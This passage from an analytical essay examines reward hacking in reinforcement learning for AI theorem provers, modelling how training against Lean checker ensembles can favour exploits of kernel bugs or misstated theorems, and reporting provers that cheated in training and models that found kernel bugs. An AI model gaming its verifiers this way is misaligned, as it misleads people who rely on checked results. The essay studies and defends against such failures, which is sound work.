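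Developers mostly reward acceptance by the checker. GasStationManager named DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and AlphaProof as systems that use the checker's verdict directly as the reward. Some developers add other preferences. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), which describes a prover with 560 billion parameters, kept one accepted attempt per problem for supervised training before reinforcement learning, and favoured attempts that were short or used few tool calls. A rule like this would favour a ten-line exploit over a long, genuine proof of the same theorem.

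The premise most likely to fail in practice is that all checkers must accept, because running several checkers on every attempt takes computing time. Rute proposed a fast checker for the training loop and more rigorous checks for final results. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* took its reward from a single service that compiles Lean proofs in bulk. In such setups, exploits of one checker earn reward, and later checks catch those outside the shared set $S$. According to the Lean 4.33.0 release notes, some of the kernel bugs fixed in that version survive export to a file and also affect Comparator, unless the user also runs an external checker such as nanoda. Running the whole ensemble inside the loop removes the reward for exploits outside $S$, so anything that still earns reward without proving the intended statement is in $S$.

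### The policy that training aims for

How much of what the ensemble accepts will be exploits? The usual training objective has an exact optimum, which gives an answer. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$, so that the model does not forget what it knew. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over samples from the new policy $\pi$. For a statement $x$, the objective is

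$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Substituting the formula into the definition of KL divergence and rearranging gives

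$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)\big].$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise. So $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer.

With a reward of 0 or 1, the exponential takes only two values. Training multiplies the probability of each accepted submission by $e^{1/\beta}$ and of each rejected one by 1, and then rescales everything. For any two accepted submissions $y_1$ and $y_2$,

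$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

Accepted submissions keep their relative probabilities. In a toy example from Dymetman, five outputs start with probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%, and the verifier accepts the first three. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, the probabilities approach 20%, 44%, 36%, 0% and 0%. If the first output is an exploit, it makes up a fifth of accepted outputs both before and after training, but its overall frequency doubles.

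Dymetman calls the limit the filtered model, which is the starting policy conditioned on acceptance. Sampling from it is the same as sampling repeatedly from the starting policy and keeping only what the ensemble accepts. In this ideal case, training only stops the policy from producing outputs the ensemble rejects, and makes it no better at distinguishing honest proofs from exploits.

The result does not depend much on the exact training recipe. Some developers reward a policy for at least one success in $k$ attempts, and *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives an optimum of the same exponential form for that objective, with a different effective $\beta$ for each prompt. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) analyzes idealized policy updates. Each update reweights correct responses against incorrect ones by an amount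 that depends only on the current success rate, and the log-odds of success, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, rise with each update. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves that Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most widely used algorithm of this kind, ends with a higher probability of success than it started with. These papers treat the verifier's verdict as the truth, so "success" and "correct" here mean only that the verifier accepts the response, and the guarantee of improvement applies to exploits too.

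Dymetman explains how real training can depart from the ideal. A neural network may be unable to represent the filtered model, and the pressure for acceptance then pushes it toward a few accepted outputs that it can represent easily. In his demonstration, the outputs are three-symbol sequences from a three-symbol alphabet, and the verifier accepts the nine whose first and last symbols match. The policy sees only the previous symbol when it chooses the next, so it has no access to the first symbol when it chooses the third. With a weak penalty, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol. With a weaker penalty, it put over 99% on one of them. The filtered model would have put about 49% on the six accepted sequences that mix two symbols.

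This collapse breaks the rule that accepted outputs keep their relative weights, and it could favour either honest proofs or exploits. If a policy has one reliable honest proof and one awkward exploit, the exploit may vanish. But an exploit that works as a fixed block of text is easier to memorize than honest proofs of a thousand different theorems. Collapse therefore probably helps exploits more often than it hurts them, though Dymetman's experiment didn't involve proofs and can't show whether this is true.

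### What share of accepted proofs are exploits

For a given statement, let $h$ be the probability that the starting policy writes an honest proof, meaning a valid one that every checker accepts, and let $e$ be the probability that it writes a member of the shared set. Training multiplies both by the same factor, so among accepted submissions

$$\text{exploit share} = \frac{e}{h+e}.$$

$\beta$ has cancelled out, so a strong penalty holds down rare exploits and rare honest proofs equally. By Dymetman's formula, a $\beta$ of about 0.23 lifts an acceptance rate of 10% to 90%, but lifts a rate of $10^{-9}$ only to about $8 \times 10^{-8}$. Developers who drop the penalty, as the LongCat team did for technical reasons, lose even this limit on rare exploits.

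Suppose a policy gets past one checker with an exploit once in a million attempts ($10^{-6}$) and past both checkers of a pair once in a billion ($10^{-9}$), so that adding the second checker cuts false acceptances a thousandfold. Nobody has measured such rates for real kernels, so these numbers only illustrate how the share behaves. Suppose also that the policy finds an honest proof of a hard theorem at a rate of $10^{-10}$ per attempt, and of an easy theorem at a rate of $10^{-3}$.

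| Statement | Rate of honest proofs | Exploit share with one checker | Exploit share with two checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy theorem | $10^{-3}$ | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Hard theorem | $10^{-10}$ | 99.99% | 91% |
| False statement | 0 | 100% | 100% |

For the hard theorem, $10^{-9}/(10^{-10} + 10^{-9})$ is about 0.91, so ten of every eleven accepted proofs are exploits even with the second checker. A third checker that cut the remaining exploits by another factor of ten would reduce the share to a half. To reduce it to about 1%, the third checker would have to be as effective as the second, removing 999 in every 1,000 of the exploits that had passed the first two checkers. For the easy theorem, the second checker makes little difference because honest proofs already far outnumber exploits.

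The same ensemble can therefore be very reliable on one theorem and nearly worthless on another, depending on the ratio of $e$ to $h$. People are most inclined to rely on checkers for theorems where $h$ is tiny. A clean record on textbook exercises is poor evidence that an accepted proof of a famous open problem is correct, even if the same policy wrote all the proofs and the same programs checked them.

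If a statement is false, then $h = 0$ and every accepted proof of it is an exploit. GasStationManager proposed planting false statements in the training set as canaries, so that any accepted proof of one would expose a faulty checker. False statements may also get in by accident, because large training sets contain many statements that a program translated from ordinary mathematical language, and a translation error can make a true theorem false. The LongCat team found inconsistencies even in the official statements of published benchmarks, which could make those statements impossible to prove properly.

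The usual filtering of training problems does not remove this risk. For reinforcement learning, the LongCat team selected problems that earlier versions of the model had solved sometimes but not always. This is sensible, because a problem with no successes gives the policy no learning signal. The filter also excludes false statements, but only until an exploit works on them. A false statement then has a pass rate above zero and qualifies for training, because it looks like a hard problem that the model has just begun to solve.

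### How long blind sampling takes

An exploit can only earn a reward after the policy has produced it once. If every sample has the same small chance $e$ of hitting the shared set, the chance of at least one hit in $N$ samples is

$$1 - (1-e)^N \approx 1 - \exp(-eN).$$

For $e = 10^{-9}$, this comes to about 10% for a hundred million samples, 63% for a billion and more than 99.99% for ten billion. A run with 100,000 statements, 64 attempts at each per pass and sixteen passes makes 102 million attempts, so it would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of finding a shared exploit even if nothing in the process searched for one.

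In the same run, the policy makes 1,024 attempts at each hard theorem. At $h = 10^{-10}$, the chance that any of them is an honest proof is about one in ten million. Even if 10,000 of the statements were that hard, the chance of an honest proof for even one of them would be about one in a thousand. The exploit has better odds partly because its rate is ten times higher and partly because a sufficiently general exploit would work in any of the run's 102 million attempts, whereas an honest proof of a theorem has to appear among the attempts at that theorem.

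### How one exploit spreads

Many kernel bugs are general in this sense because they allow a proof of `False`, from which any statement follows. Lean 4.32.2 fixed a bug that let a metaprogram prove `False` "or any other theorem". An honest proof proves the statement it was written for, and its methods may help with a few related ones. The trick of defining P as the Riemann Hypothesis is also limited, since it works only when a challenge leaves a definition open.

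The first success can have a large effect, because GRPO gives rare successes extra weight. It samples a group of attempts at a statement, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. When half of the group succeeds, each success has a weight of 1. A lone success among 64 attempts has a weight of about 7.9. An exploit on an easy theorem is reinforced alongside many valid proofs, but on a theorem that the policy cannot otherwise prove, only the exploit is reinforced.

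Suppose training raises the exploit's rate to one in a thousand attempts, and the policy uses it equally often on all statements. With 64 attempts per statement, about 6% of statements will now have at least one successful exploit per pass. In a set of 100,000 statements, the next updates will reinforce the same text on about 6,200 of them, attached to different theorems.

The easy theorem in the table is no longer safe either. Only one in a million of its accepted proofs was an exploit when shared exploits occurred at their starting rate of $10^{-9}$. At a rate of one in a thousand, they are as common as its honest proofs and make up half of what the ensemble accepts. The formula for the optimum treats each statement separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them, so an exploit learned on a hopeless theorem can displace honest proofs of theorems the network could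 already prove. The pass rate may jump when an exploit spreads this way. The LongCat team saw such a jump around the 80th training step and traced it to cheating, though the cheating used gaps in the checks around Lean rather than a flaw shared by several kernels.

### A reward too rare to learn from

Even if this arithmetic is right, training may never get started. If a shared exploit has probability $10^{-9}$ per attempt, the chance that a group of 64 attempts contains one is about 1 in 16 million. When every attempt in a group fails, every score equals the average and GRPO makes no update. An invalid proof that nearly passes the checkers gets the same zero as gibberish, so the scores don't guide the policy toward the shared set.

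Requiring all checkers to accept makes a shared exploit even harder to learn. A policy trained against one checker might discover a way past it and then happen on a variant that also defeats the second. If both checkers are used from the start, the first discovery gets no reward. Even one success against both doesn't ensure that the policy learns the exploit, because going from a rate of $10^{-9}$ to even odds requires the log-odds to rise by about 20.7. If the first success only doubled the rate, the policy would need another 500 million samples, on average, to find the next one. Before then, the run might end or other updates might undo the gain.

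This is a strong objection to the picture of blind sampling, and it also shows that the timing of the second checker matters. With both checkers in place at the beginning of training, a shared exploit is a one-in-a-billion event. Suppose instead that a developer trains against the first checker alone until the policy reliably gets past it on the hard theorem, and only then adds the second. By then nearly all accepted submissions are exploits, and if they have kept their relative weights, one in a thousand also beats the second checker. A group of 64 now contains a shared exploit about 6% of the time, which is frequent enough to learn from.

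Rewards for partial progress could also lead the policy gradually toward an exploit. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) gives credit for individual tactics, based on where Lean reports the first error. This should mostly help honest proofs, because the opening steps of a sound argument earn some reward even if the policy can't finish it. That would raise $h$ and so lower the exploit share. But the scheme also credits each step of an exploit that compiles.

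The main reply to the objection is that capable models do not have to sample blindly. Lean's source code and bug reports are public. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the firm found a bug in one of Lean's string functions while trying out GPT-5.6 on code review, then used the bug to get a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem marked as checked. That bug was outside the kernel. Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to help find the kernel bug that led to version 4.32.1. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported another kernel bug he had found with the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two different exploits for it, both of which Nanoda rejected.

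OpenAI's models also produced an exploit for the proposition bug that the official kernel had shared with nanoda. Lean's developers added the exploit to their tests, though the notes for Lean version 4.33.1 give nanoda's result only for the original bogus proof. Someone who wants to fool a particular checker can also consult Lean's kernel arena, which publishes its test cases with explanations. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* explains a false proof that several versions of the official kernel accepted and nanoda rejects, and Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* explains one that nanoda accepted until its developer fixed the checker.

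A model that can run the checkers separately gains even more. Suppose it takes a million trials to find an exploit of the first checker, and one in a thousand variants of that exploit also defeats the second. If the model gets only the joint verdict, it needs about a billion trials. If it gets each verdict separately, it can find an exploit of the first checker in a million trials and then try about a thousand variants of it on the second, for a total of about 1,001,000. The same is true of the attacker in Littlewood and Strigini's example, whose efforts for each server add up if he can guess the passwords one at a time but multiply if he has to guess them all at once.

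Provers increasingly have the means to do this during training. LongCat-Flash-Prover calls Lean tools during an attempt and revises its proof before submitting it. The outcome reward is still 0 or 1, but the tools give the policy far more information within each attempt. Even a slight tendency to look for flaws could then greatly raise the rate of shared exploits. If the policy probed the checkers in one attempt in 10,000, and one in 1,000 of those attempts succeeded, the rate would be $10^{-7}$, a hundred times the blind rate in the example. A run of 102 million attempts would then produce about ten shared exploits on average, and each success would reinforce both the exploit and the habit of looking for one.

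The objection is weaker but still substantial. In the public cases where models found faults in Lean, people were examining code or looking for bugs, as far as the reports describe their methods. None of the release notes mentions a policy that found a kernel flaw while training on theorems. Provers that learned to cheat in training used easier methods, such as DeepSeek's unfinished proofs, and training gives a policy little incentive to look for a rare flaw in two kernels while a common one in the surrounding software earns the same reward. Developers can also restore much of the original difficulty by keeping the checkers' source code and separate verdicts out of the training environment. They can't remove what the model learned about Lean before this training began, but published bugs are useful only against programs that still have them. Developers therefore have a reason to update the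 checkers during long training runs, even though it is tempting to leave a working setup alone.

The objection also concerns only how soon training finds a shared exploit, if it ever does. Someone looking at an accepted proof of a very hard theorem already knows that something rare has happened, and needs to know whether it was an exploit or a valid proof. If $e$ is $10^{-15}$ and $h$ is $10^{-17}$, an ordinary run will almost certainly end with no accepted proof, but if one appears, it is an exploit with 99% probability. As models improve at mathematics, $h$ rises, which lowers the share of exploits. But they are also getting better at finding bugs in checkers, which raises $e$, and nobody has measured whether $e$ or $h$ is rising faster.

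## The kinds of weakness that checkers share

How often a policy finds a shared exploit depends on which invalid submissions all the checkers accept, and there are at least four reasons they might accept the same one. One checker may contain code copied from another. Two developers may have misread the same rule. Two checkers may rely on the same outside component, such as a parser. Finally, the theorem may be misstated or the logic itself flawed, so that every checker works correctly and still accepts an invalid submission. A proof can also get past two checkers through two unrelated bugs, which requires no shared weakness. The four shared weaknesses need largely different remedies, since rewriting copied code, for example, does not fix a misstated theorem.

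### Copied code

Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean, partly so that he could state and prove theorems about the kernel in the same language. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, the checker derives directly from the official C++ kernel, "likely shares some implementation bugs with it" and is not really an independent implementation.

A July 2026 bug involving nested inductive types confirmed this. In a nested inductive type, the type being defined appears inside another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. The official kernel generates an auxiliary type to replace the nested part, then checks that auxiliary type. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* explains that if the outer type takes an argument that none of its constructors uses, the argument drops out of the auxiliary type, so a kernel that checks only the auxiliary type does not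 check the argument. A submission could hide a malformed expression in that argument and then prove `False`.

*Postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, a forum summary of the developers' account, reports that lean4lean, whose code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's, had the same bug. Nanoda did check the argument. An ensemble of the official kernel and lean4lean would have given no protection against this bug, even though the two programs have different authors and are written in different languages. Translating a program into a safer language can remove memory faults, but a faithful translation will still lack any check that the original lacks.

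A port may not inherit all of the original checker's faults. Versions 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0 of the official kernel accepted another proof of `False` because of a fault in their cache of established equalities, according to Lean's description of the test `rec-missing-ih`. A table from late August 2026 shows that Lean4lean rejected that proof, presumably because Carneiro had ported the rules for inductive types but not that cache.

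The obvious way to check for copied code is to read the programs' histories. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"* states that nanobruijn is a fork of nanoda's library with a different way of representing variables. When the history is missing, shared quirks in behaviour can reveal a common source. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site where anyone can enter a checker, includes 30 corner cases that a checker may either accept or reject. In its table of 28 November 2026, nanobruijn and nanoda have the same result on all 30, including two on which both run out of time, while nanoda and the official kernel disagree on five.

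By the same measure, con-leche, con-ron, con-ron-stream and con-agua look like one family. They agree on all 30 corner cases, and they are the only four of the Arena's 36 checkers to accept the case `large-elim-maybe-prop`, even though con-leche is written in Lean, con-ron and con-ron-stream in Rust, and con-agua in assembly language. The joint statement on the Riemann Hypothesis proof named both con-leche and con-ron, but counting them as two independent votes probably counts one design twice. Copied code is harmless where it is correct, and both checkers come with a correctness argument, so the overlap matters less than it would for most programs.

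### A shared misreading

Someone who writes a Lean checker without copying an existing one still has to learn the rules, and Lean has no complete written specification. Breitner (2026), in *Lean Kernel Arena*, the chat thread about the site he runs, wrote that there is "not much more to rely on for a specification than the official kernel". He asked whether the kernel is itself the specification, including its odd behaviour in corner cases. If it is, a checker that reproduces one of the kernel's faults complies with the specification until somebody recognizes the fault.

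Separately written checkers become more alike when their authors settle doubtful cases by following the official kernel, as happened in January 2026. Nanoda accepted declarations labelled as theorems whose statements weren't propositions. Breitner agreed that nobody could use this to prove `False`, but the official kernel and lean4lean both rejected such declarations, and he thought it best for checkers to agree. Within half an hour Chris Bailey, nanoda's author, had added the check. The change was reasonable and probably improved nanoda, but an author who follows the official kernel in this way will sometimes copy a mistake.

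The proposition bug that the official kernel shared with nanoda in the summer of 2026 may have come about in this way. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, a rule called proof irrelevance. If one proof held the value "true" and another proof of the same proposition held "false", extracting those values would make true equal to false. The kernel must therefore not allow data to be extracted from proofs, so it has to check whether a given type is a proposition.

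Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-subst-prop"* describes a proof that defeats this decision. The kernel evaluates an expression to determine what kind of type it is handling, and checks whether the result is `Prop`. In this proof the evaluation gets stuck, which the affected kernels treated as "not a proposition", so they allowed the extraction. This can happen because Lean's built-in equality test is not transitive. The test may succeed for a and b and for b and c, but fail for a and c. A proof can therefore declare a type where the evaluation succeeds and then use it where the evaluation gets stuck. The official kernel has been repaired to report an error when the evaluation gets stuck. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"* covers a variant that extracts the data through the induction rule, so forbidding only the first form of extraction would not have been enough.

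We don't know why both kernels had this fault. "If it doesn't come out as `Prop`, it is ordinary data" is a natural way to write the test, and it gives the right answer whenever the evaluation finishes, so two programmers could easily have written it independently. Bailey might also have followed the official source code. Either way, the case is evidence against ranking checkers by ancestry alone. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean, a port of the official kernel, did not have the bug, so an ensemble of those two would probably have rejected a proof that the official kernel and the independently written nanoda both accepted.

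One way to look for misreadings is to compare how checkers handle questions that the rules don't address. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"* contains a declaration that a strict reading of the rules would exclude, but from which nobody has managed to prove `False`. In the November table, 17 checkers accept it, 17 reject it and two decline it. The split is mildly reassuring because it shows that the checkers' developers did not all take their answer from one source. Disagreement can't expose a misreading that every checker shares, so the more thorough remedy is to define the logic formally and prove that the checker conforms to the definition. Any misreading would then have to be in the definition, which is much shorter than a program and can be examined by anyone.

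### A shared component

Checkers also depend on software that their authors did not write. The checkers in the Arena all read files in the JSON-based text format that lean4export produces. If the exporter wrote down a different theorem from the one in the source, every checker would verify the wrong theorem, even if it worked correctly. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, notes that an external checker also needs a parser to read the file and a printer to display results, though neither is part of the kernel. A parser that misread a name or a number could cause the checker to verify a different theorem. Breitner expected authors to use a ready-made JSON parser, and two authors working in the same language may well choose the same one.

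The exported file also contains results computed by the official kernel, including the rules for evaluating functions defined by induction on each inductive type. A re-checker is supposed to derive these rules itself and compare them with the imported ones. For a time, nanoda compared the imported rules with themselves, so any rule would pass, according to Lean's notes on the test `nat-rec-rules`. The test gives the natural numbers a false rule, which always returns the value for zero, and uses it to build a proof of `False`. nanoda therefore relied on the file for these rules, even though its author had written all of the checker's code himself. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes its kernel as deriving the rules afresh, perhaps in response to this bug.

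Arithmetic code is another possible shared weakness. The checker nanoda would have accepted the false proof of 2022 if it had called the same large-number code as the official kernel. A shared compiler is harder to replace. Thirteen of the 36 checkers in the November table are written in Rust, and seven are written in Lean and translated into machine code by Lean's own compiler, which has had serious bugs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) mentions proofs of `False` that exploited known faults in that compiler through `native_decide`, a tactic that accepts a compiled program's answer without checking it. Forbidding the tactic blocks such proofs, but a checker written in Lean is itself a compiled program. To exploit this, a submission would have to make the checker run miscompiled code at a point where the error affects its verdict. That sounds difficult,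 and nobody has reported it, but a correctness proof about the checker's source code doesn't rule it out.

One can test a shared component by replacing it and seeing whether any verdict changes. Two checkers in the Arena, kefir and pestka, each appear in two builds of the same version, one an ordinary program and the other compiled to WebAssembly, a format designed for web browsers. All four builds reject all 97 invalid proofs. Running a checker on processors from two manufacturers tests the hardware in the same way and takes almost no extra work. A second exporter would take more work but would benefit every checker in the ensemble.

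### Faults above every checker

Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, showed how to "prove" that 1 + 0 = 0 without a bug in any kernel. He made the plus sign on natural numbers stand for multiplication. The theorem then compiles, passes the official tools of the time, and is displayed as 1 + 0 = 0, but the kernel has checked that 1 × 0 = 0. Comparator would catch the changed definition, but not a mistake in the Challenge file.

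Such mistakes are common. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks over 13 variants of five collections of Lean problems that developers use to measure theorem provers, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 have a mechanical certificate of a serious defect: a counterexample, a set of hypotheses that nothing can satisfy, or an unsound axiom. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that the counts are not error rates, because the variants overlap.

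One example is a problem about the smallest period of a repeating sequence. The formal statement assumed that no number smaller than N is a period. But zero is smaller than N, and under the definition used, zero is a period of every sequence. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. A prover could "solve" the problem in a line or two without any reasoning about sequences, and even a perfect kernel would accept the solution.

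The challenge about the Riemann Hypothesis had a similar weakness, and the reason is general. Let $M$ be the set of submissions that follow every rule of the logic and prove the formal statement, where that statement is not the intended one. A correct checker accepts every proof that follows the rules, so $M \subseteq F_i$ for every correct checker $i$, and therefore

$$M \subseteq F_1 \cap F_2 \cap \dots \cap F_n$$

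however large $n$ is. A checker could exclude a member of $M$ only by rejecting a proof that obeys the rules, which would be a bug. As the checkers improve, the rest of the shared set shrinks towards nothing and $M$ stays as it was.

$M$ is probably also the easiest part of the shared set for a policy in training to reach. Exploiting a kernel bug may take hash collisions or a carefully jammed evaluation, whereas ordinary tactics can detect by themselves that two hypotheses contradict each other. On statements with contradictory hypotheses, the rate $e$ of shared exploits could be closer to one in ten than to one in a billion. The exploit works only on those statements, but a policy can learn to look for such contradictions and would be rewarded for it wherever the training set contains them.

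Tests for this kind of fault have to examine the statement, since nothing is wrong with the proof. A test can search for a counterexample or try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone. Ammanamanchi and colleagues do both, and also flag places where Lean's conventions may surprise a translator. For instance, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. These checks take little effort, but they can't establish that a statement means what its author intended. A second person can formalize the same problem without seeing the first version and then try to prove the two equivalent. This catches slips in formalization but not errors in the original problem. In one of the collections, the informal problem had two variables swapped.

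An inconsistent logic would be a more sweeping fault of the same type. If Lean's rules allowed a proof of `False`, every correct kernel would accept it. Nobody knows of such a flaw. The July bug was in a program, which accepted something the logic's rules forbid. Con-leche's guarantee depends on set theory being consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Translating proofs into a different logic would give partial protection. Most mathematicians would worry much less about an inconsistent logic than about somebody copying the theorem incorrectly.

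### Joint errors in the Lean Kernel Arena

The Arena is the closest equivalent in proof checking to Knight and Leveson's experiment. It runs each checker on the same tests and publishes every verdict. The table of 28 November 2026 covers 36 checkers in fourteen languages, including COBOL, TeX and Fortran. The tests include 97 invalid proofs. Nine checkers accept at least one of these, and the other 27 accept none, though some of the 27 declined to judge a few.

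| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs accepted | Of these, accepted by another checker too | Invalid proofs declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tenet-jvm | Java | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| nanoclo | Rust | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| vow-lean-kernel | Vow | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| canonical-min | Lean | 2 | 1 | 59 |
| lazylean | C++ | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| rpylean | Python | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| metalean-slow | Lean | 4 | 4 | 19 |
| metalean-fast | Lean | 5 | 4 | 3 |
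| nanoclo-fortran | Fortran | 6 | 5 | 0 |

Take nanoclo, which accepts two, and lazylean, which accepts three. If their errors were independent, the expected number of joint errors would be

$$97 \times \frac{2}{97} \times \frac{3}{97} \approx 0.06.$$

The checker nanoclo accepts two invalid proofs, and lazylean accepts both of them too. Adding nanoclo to lazylean would therefore correct only one of lazylean's three errors, and adding lazylean to nanoclo would correct none of nanoclo's. If nanoclo's two errors had fallen at random among the 97 tests, the chance that both would be among lazylean's three would be about 1 in 1,550.

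One striking pair out of many proves little, so the same calculation is needed for all 36 pairs of the nine checkers. If the checkers' errors were independent, the expected total would be 3.7 joint errors, but the table contains 29. Some of the excess comes from closely related checkers. Metalean-slow and metalean-fast are the same version of one program, and nanoclo-fortran is presumably a port of nanoclo, since it has both of nanoclo's errors and agrees with it on every corner case that both answered. Without those two pairs, there are still 23 joint errors, compared with an expected 3.4.

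Nanoclo and lazylean do not seem closely related. They give opposite answers on six of the corner cases, whereas nanobruijn and its parent agree on all of them. This is only a hint, because the table doesn't record ancestry, but it suggests that nanoclo and lazylean failed together for some reason other than wholesale copying.

A better explanation is that a few tests are hard, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict. All 29 false acceptances in the table fall on 14 of the 97 tests, while errors scattered independently would have fallen on about 25. Many of the other tests are elementary exercises. If only the 14 hard tests count, the chance of lazylean's errors including both of nanoclo's errors is higher, at about 1 in 30, which is still low but no longer astonishing.

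The hardest test is `rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested`, which six checkers written in five programming languages wrongly accept: nanoclo, nanoclo-fortran, lazylean, vow-lean-kernel and the two versions of metalean. If their errors were independent, their individual scores would predict fewer than two such proofs in ten million times as many tests. Any ensemble drawn only from these six would have accepted the proof. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all reject it, so nobody who used the established checkers was at risk from it. As its name indicates, the test concerns nested inductive types, where the official kernel had its bug in July. Of the seven tests that more than one checker wrongly accepts, four have "nested" in their names.

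Two checkers can also accept the same proof for different reasons. In the late-August table, rpylean accepted `rec-missing-ih`, whose author had chosen its constants so that certain hash values would collide inside the official C++ kernel. A Python program is very unlikely to have reproduced those collisions, so rpylean must have had a different weakness.

### Why a perfect score says little

The Arena's invalid proofs test for bugs that somebody already knew about. Anyone can download them, and the site ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept. Breitner advised newcomers who don't know where to start to take the introductory tests in order and improve their program until each one passes. This is a good way to write a checker, but it means that developers have used the tests to shape their programs, so a perfect score partly reflects how diligently they worked through them.

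The official kernel's history shows how little such a score can mean. In February 2026 Breitner reported that it, lean4lean and nanoda had each passed all the tests in the Arena, though not all at the same time. By late August the Arena included two proofs of `False` that version 4.28.0 of the official kernel accepts. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* records a perfect 49 out of 49 for another fork of nanoda, from a time when the Arena had only 49 invalid proofs. That score did not show how sonanoda would handle the 48 invalid proofs added since, which are the ones that would have mattered to someone searching for a flaw to exploit.

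The checkers are not a random sample either. Canonical-min declined 59 of the 97 invalid proofs, and some other entries are plainly experiments. Nobody would build a serious ensemble from these unfinished programs, and their joint errors may overstate how often finished programs fail together. But a finished program may look better than it is, because its author has had longer to fix every fault in the public list. The 97 proofs also don't come from a source that resembles a policy, so two errors in 97 tests is not a failure rate for anything that people or models actually submit. The data do support the claim that checkers written by different authors in different languages can fail together far more often than independence predicts, even on a task as exactly defined as this one.

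The most useful measurement would be to run the false proof from each newly found bug on every existing checker before disclosing the bug. Because the verdicts would show how the checkers handle a fault their authors hadn't prepared for, a few dozen such results would be worth more than another thousand published tests.

### Kernels written with the help of language models

The Arena grew from five checkers in February 2026 to 36 by late November. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes writing a checker as achievable for a "citizen scientist", but not in an afternoon. Somebody probably had a language model's help with a kernel in COBOL or TeX, though the table does not record who. Vow-lean-kernel has the clearest connection to language models, because its author designed the Vow language for AI agents to program in, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*. The page describes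 it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the checker is one of the six that accept the nested proof. One program is not enough to draw conclusions about models in general.

Model-written kernels will probably share faults. The source code of the official kernel and nanoda is public, and a model may have seen both in training, so a kernel written "from scratch" could reproduce parts of either without anyone knowing. The version history, the best evidence of copying between human authors, would not reveal the copying. If models tend to misunderstand the same difficult rule, every author who relies on them will also get the same misunderstanding.

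Generating many kernels from one model helps only with faults that the model doesn't make every time. If a model omits a particular check half of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance that ten kernels all lack it is about one in a thousand. If the model always omits the check, every kernel lacks it, however many are generated. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, $\theta(x) = 1$ across this model's kernels for any proof $x$ that only the missing check would reject. Using several models may help, as long as they don't all omit the same check.

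A checker may also share the prover's mistakes when one model, or two closely related ones, writes both the checker and the proofs. A model that has learned a rule incorrectly may leave the check for it out of the kernel and then write proofs that break the rule, with no attempt to exploit the checker. The invalid proofs that the policy is most likely to submit would then be among those the checker is most likely to accept. There is less reason to expect a human-written kernel to share the prover's mistakes.

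An experiment could measure how large these effects are, and it would cost much less than Knight and Leveson's did. Several models would each write several kernels from the same description, without access to the Arena's tests or to existing kernels. The experimenters would then run all the kernels on unpublished invalid proofs and compare how often two kernels from the same model fail on the same proof with how often two kernels from different models do. They should also include kernels written by people. If kernels from different models failed together at least as often as kernels from the same model, the recent growth in the number of Lean checkers would have added much less protection than it seems to.

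## Different bugs combined in one proof

In July 2026, a false proof got past both the official Lean kernel and nanoda through two unrelated bugs. Four months earlier, Leonardo de Moura had argued that fooling several Lean kernels would require exploiting the same bug in all of them at once. If that were true, ensembles would be very strong, since separately written programs often have different bugs.

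### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly apply the same rule: halve the number if it is even, or multiply it by three and add one if it is odd. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found a counterexample, despite extensive testing.

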